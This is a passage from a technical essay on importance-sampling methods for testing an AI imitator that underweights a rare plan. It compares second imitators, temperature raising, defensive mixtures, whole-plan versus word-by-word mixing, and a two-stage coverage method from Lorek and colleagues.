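Different imitators are likely to underweight some of the same outputs. The models in LeBrun and colleagues' experiment all tended to give rare sentences too little probability. They may not have underweighted the same sentences, but models trained on the same data will lack the same examples. Similarly, two chess imitators that aren't given the players' clock times will average over the same situations.

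A tester can choose the second imitator based on the likely reason the first one rarely produces B. If post-training made B rare, an earlier version of the same model may still produce it, and sampling from that version requires no new training. If the data contain too few examples of B, the second imitator needs data from other people or other situations. If people do B by a method the model cannot carry out, a second model of the same ability will probably fail too.

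Comparing two imitators also takes no human time. A computer can draw 100,000 actions from the second one and calculate the probability that the first gives to each. If the second gives B a tenth of its true probability, about 50 of these actions will come from B, and the second will give them about 50 times the probability that the first does. The tester can then ask people about those actions. Agreement between the imitators is only weak evidence that they are right, because both may be wrong about B.

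### Broad distributions

The simplest defence against an unknown gap is to give every possible action some probability. Li and colleagues note that Owen and Zhou used a uniform distribution to limit the weights when the possible outcomes lie in a bounded region.

Mixing in random choices works when there are few options. A chess player picking at random from 30 legal moves has a 1 in 30 chance of making any particular one. If a fifth of 500 draws are random moves, the test misses a given move in less than 4 per cent of runs, even if the imitator never plays it. But a sequence of ten moves with 30 options each has about 6 × 10¹⁴ possibilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-word plans, nearly all of them nonsense. Even if B could be worded in 10¹⁰⁰ different ways, random writing would practically never produce it.

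Raising the sampling temperature is a milder way to broaden the imitator, and it seems to help in the worked example. A temperature of 2 replaces every probability with its square root and then rescales the results. If each group is a single action and the tester keeps only draws in R, the share of B rises from 0.2 per cent to 3.2 per cent. Using these draws as the second source cuts the chance of a miss to 2.6 per cent.

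Raising the temperature works badly for long texts because it flattens the probabilities at every word. Suppose an imitator gives each of ten sensible next words a probability of 9.9 per cent and spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly over 50,000 unsuitable ones. At a temperature of 2, the unsuitable words have a combined probability of 88 per cent, so almost every plan would contain one within its first few words. A modest increase in temperature does less damage but also helps less with B.

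### Mixing whole plans or single words

When both sources are language models, the tester can either choose one at random to generate the whole plan or mix their probabilities for each successive word, so that both contribute to the same plan.

Hesterberg's bound holds when whole plans are mixed, because each plan then has at least α times its probability under r. With word-by-word mixing, this minimum applies to each word separately, so a plan of L words is guaranteed only αᴸ times its probability under r. With α = 0.2 and 100 words, the upper limit on the weight grows from 5 to about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

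The real difference is usually much smaller than this worst case, and it can go either way. Suppose a plan has two parts. Let u be the probability of the first part under q₀ divided by its probability under r, and let v be the same ratio for the second part. As multiples of the plan's probability under r, the two methods give it

whole plans: α + (1 − α) · u · v

part by part: [α + (1 − α) · u] · [α + (1 − α) · v].

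Subtracting the second from the first leaves α(1 − α)(1 − u)(1 − v). This is positive when q₀ under-weights both parts relative to r, so mixing whole plans is better in that case. It is negative when q₀ under-weights one part and over-weights the other relative to r.

For example, suppose r is accurate and the tilted imitator produces a plan 1/500 as often as people do, with the error spread evenly over five places in the plan. Mixing whole plans produces the plan about a fifth as often as people do. Mixing at each of the five places produces it about 1/67 as often, which is still better than the tilted imitator alone.

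Suppose instead that the plan combines an unusual idea with a lot of technical detail. The tilted imitator under-weights the idea 500-fold but writes the detail well, while the second source has the idea but under-weights the detail 1,000-fold. Mixing the sources over whole plans gives this plan about 0.0018 times its human probability, because neither source can write it well alone. Mixing them separately for each part gives it about 0.16 times its human probability, which is about 90 times as much.

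The tester can use both methods, because a whole-plan mixture can include the word-by-word mixture as a component, and every component keeps its own guarantee. The tilt makes word-by-word mixing harder in practice, though. Multiplying by exp(βU) requires the utility of a finished plan, so word-by-word mixing needs a model that developers have already trained to favour useful plans. People can take part only if they are willing to continue a machine's half-written sentences, and those continuations would not be free demonstrations.

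### Seeking coverage before fitting

A defensive mixture keeps the original proposal and adds a protective component. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) instead build a proposal in two stages, first making sure it reaches the rare event and then fitting it closely. They estimate the probability that a score exceeds a threshold when its inputs follow a known normal distribution.

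In the first stage, their program draws from its current proposal, keeps the draws with the highest scores and refits the proposal to them. It repeats this at higher and higher scores until it reaches the threshold. The refitting ignores importance weights, because the aim is only to reach the event. The second stage uses the weights to bring the proposal closer to the ideal one.

Fitting can ruin a proposal that has good coverage. For example, if the event is that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, the normal distribution with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal has a variance of only 0.047. It matches the bulk of the event very well, but its tail falls off so quickly that the estimate has infinite variance. Lorek and colleagues prevent this by requiring every component of their mixture to have more than half the variance of the original distribution in every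 direction.

They compared their approach with a defensive mixture in Hesterberg's style, using a share of 0.1, on an event with two separate regions and a probability of about 4.8 in a million. Over 20 runs of 100,000 draws each, the defensive mixture's estimates had a standard deviation of about 7.5 per cent of their average. Limiting the spread without the coverage stage reduced this to 1.8 per cent, and using both reduced it to 0.7 per cent. The defensive mixture found the event in every run, so the comparison concerns precision, not whether a method finds the event.

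Lorek and colleagues caution that finite variance does not make an estimate reliable for a fixed number of draws. One method they tested guarantees finite variance and gave a positive, finite estimate in all 20 runs of two problems with 62 and 100 dimensions, but the estimates varied substantially from run to run. The same caution applies to an imitator, because the undefended design already has finite variance and still usually misses B.

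Their first stage would probably not find B either. It climbs by score, which here corresponds to utility, and utility is the same for A and B. A search that starts from the imitator can therefore reach the top scores through A without finding B. Lorek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss separate regions of an event. Owen gives an example in which an older method that also climbs by score is used to estimate the probability that the larger of two normal variables exceeds 6. After ten rounds of 1,000 draws, the proposal had shifted toward large values of one variable but not the other, and the estimate was about half the true value.

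The order of the two stages may still be useful if people provide the coverage. Suppose the tester begins with ten human searches for overlooked plans, each of which uses as much of the budget as eight ordinary queries. Under the earlier assumptions, these searches find B 96 per cent of the time and leave 420 queries. If a fifth of those queries come from a source that gives B a probability of 5 per cent, the standard error is 0.0023, about half of what 500 free human choices would give. In the 4 per cent of cases where the searches miss B, the tester again relies mostly on the tilted imitator, and its weights probably won't reveal the problem.
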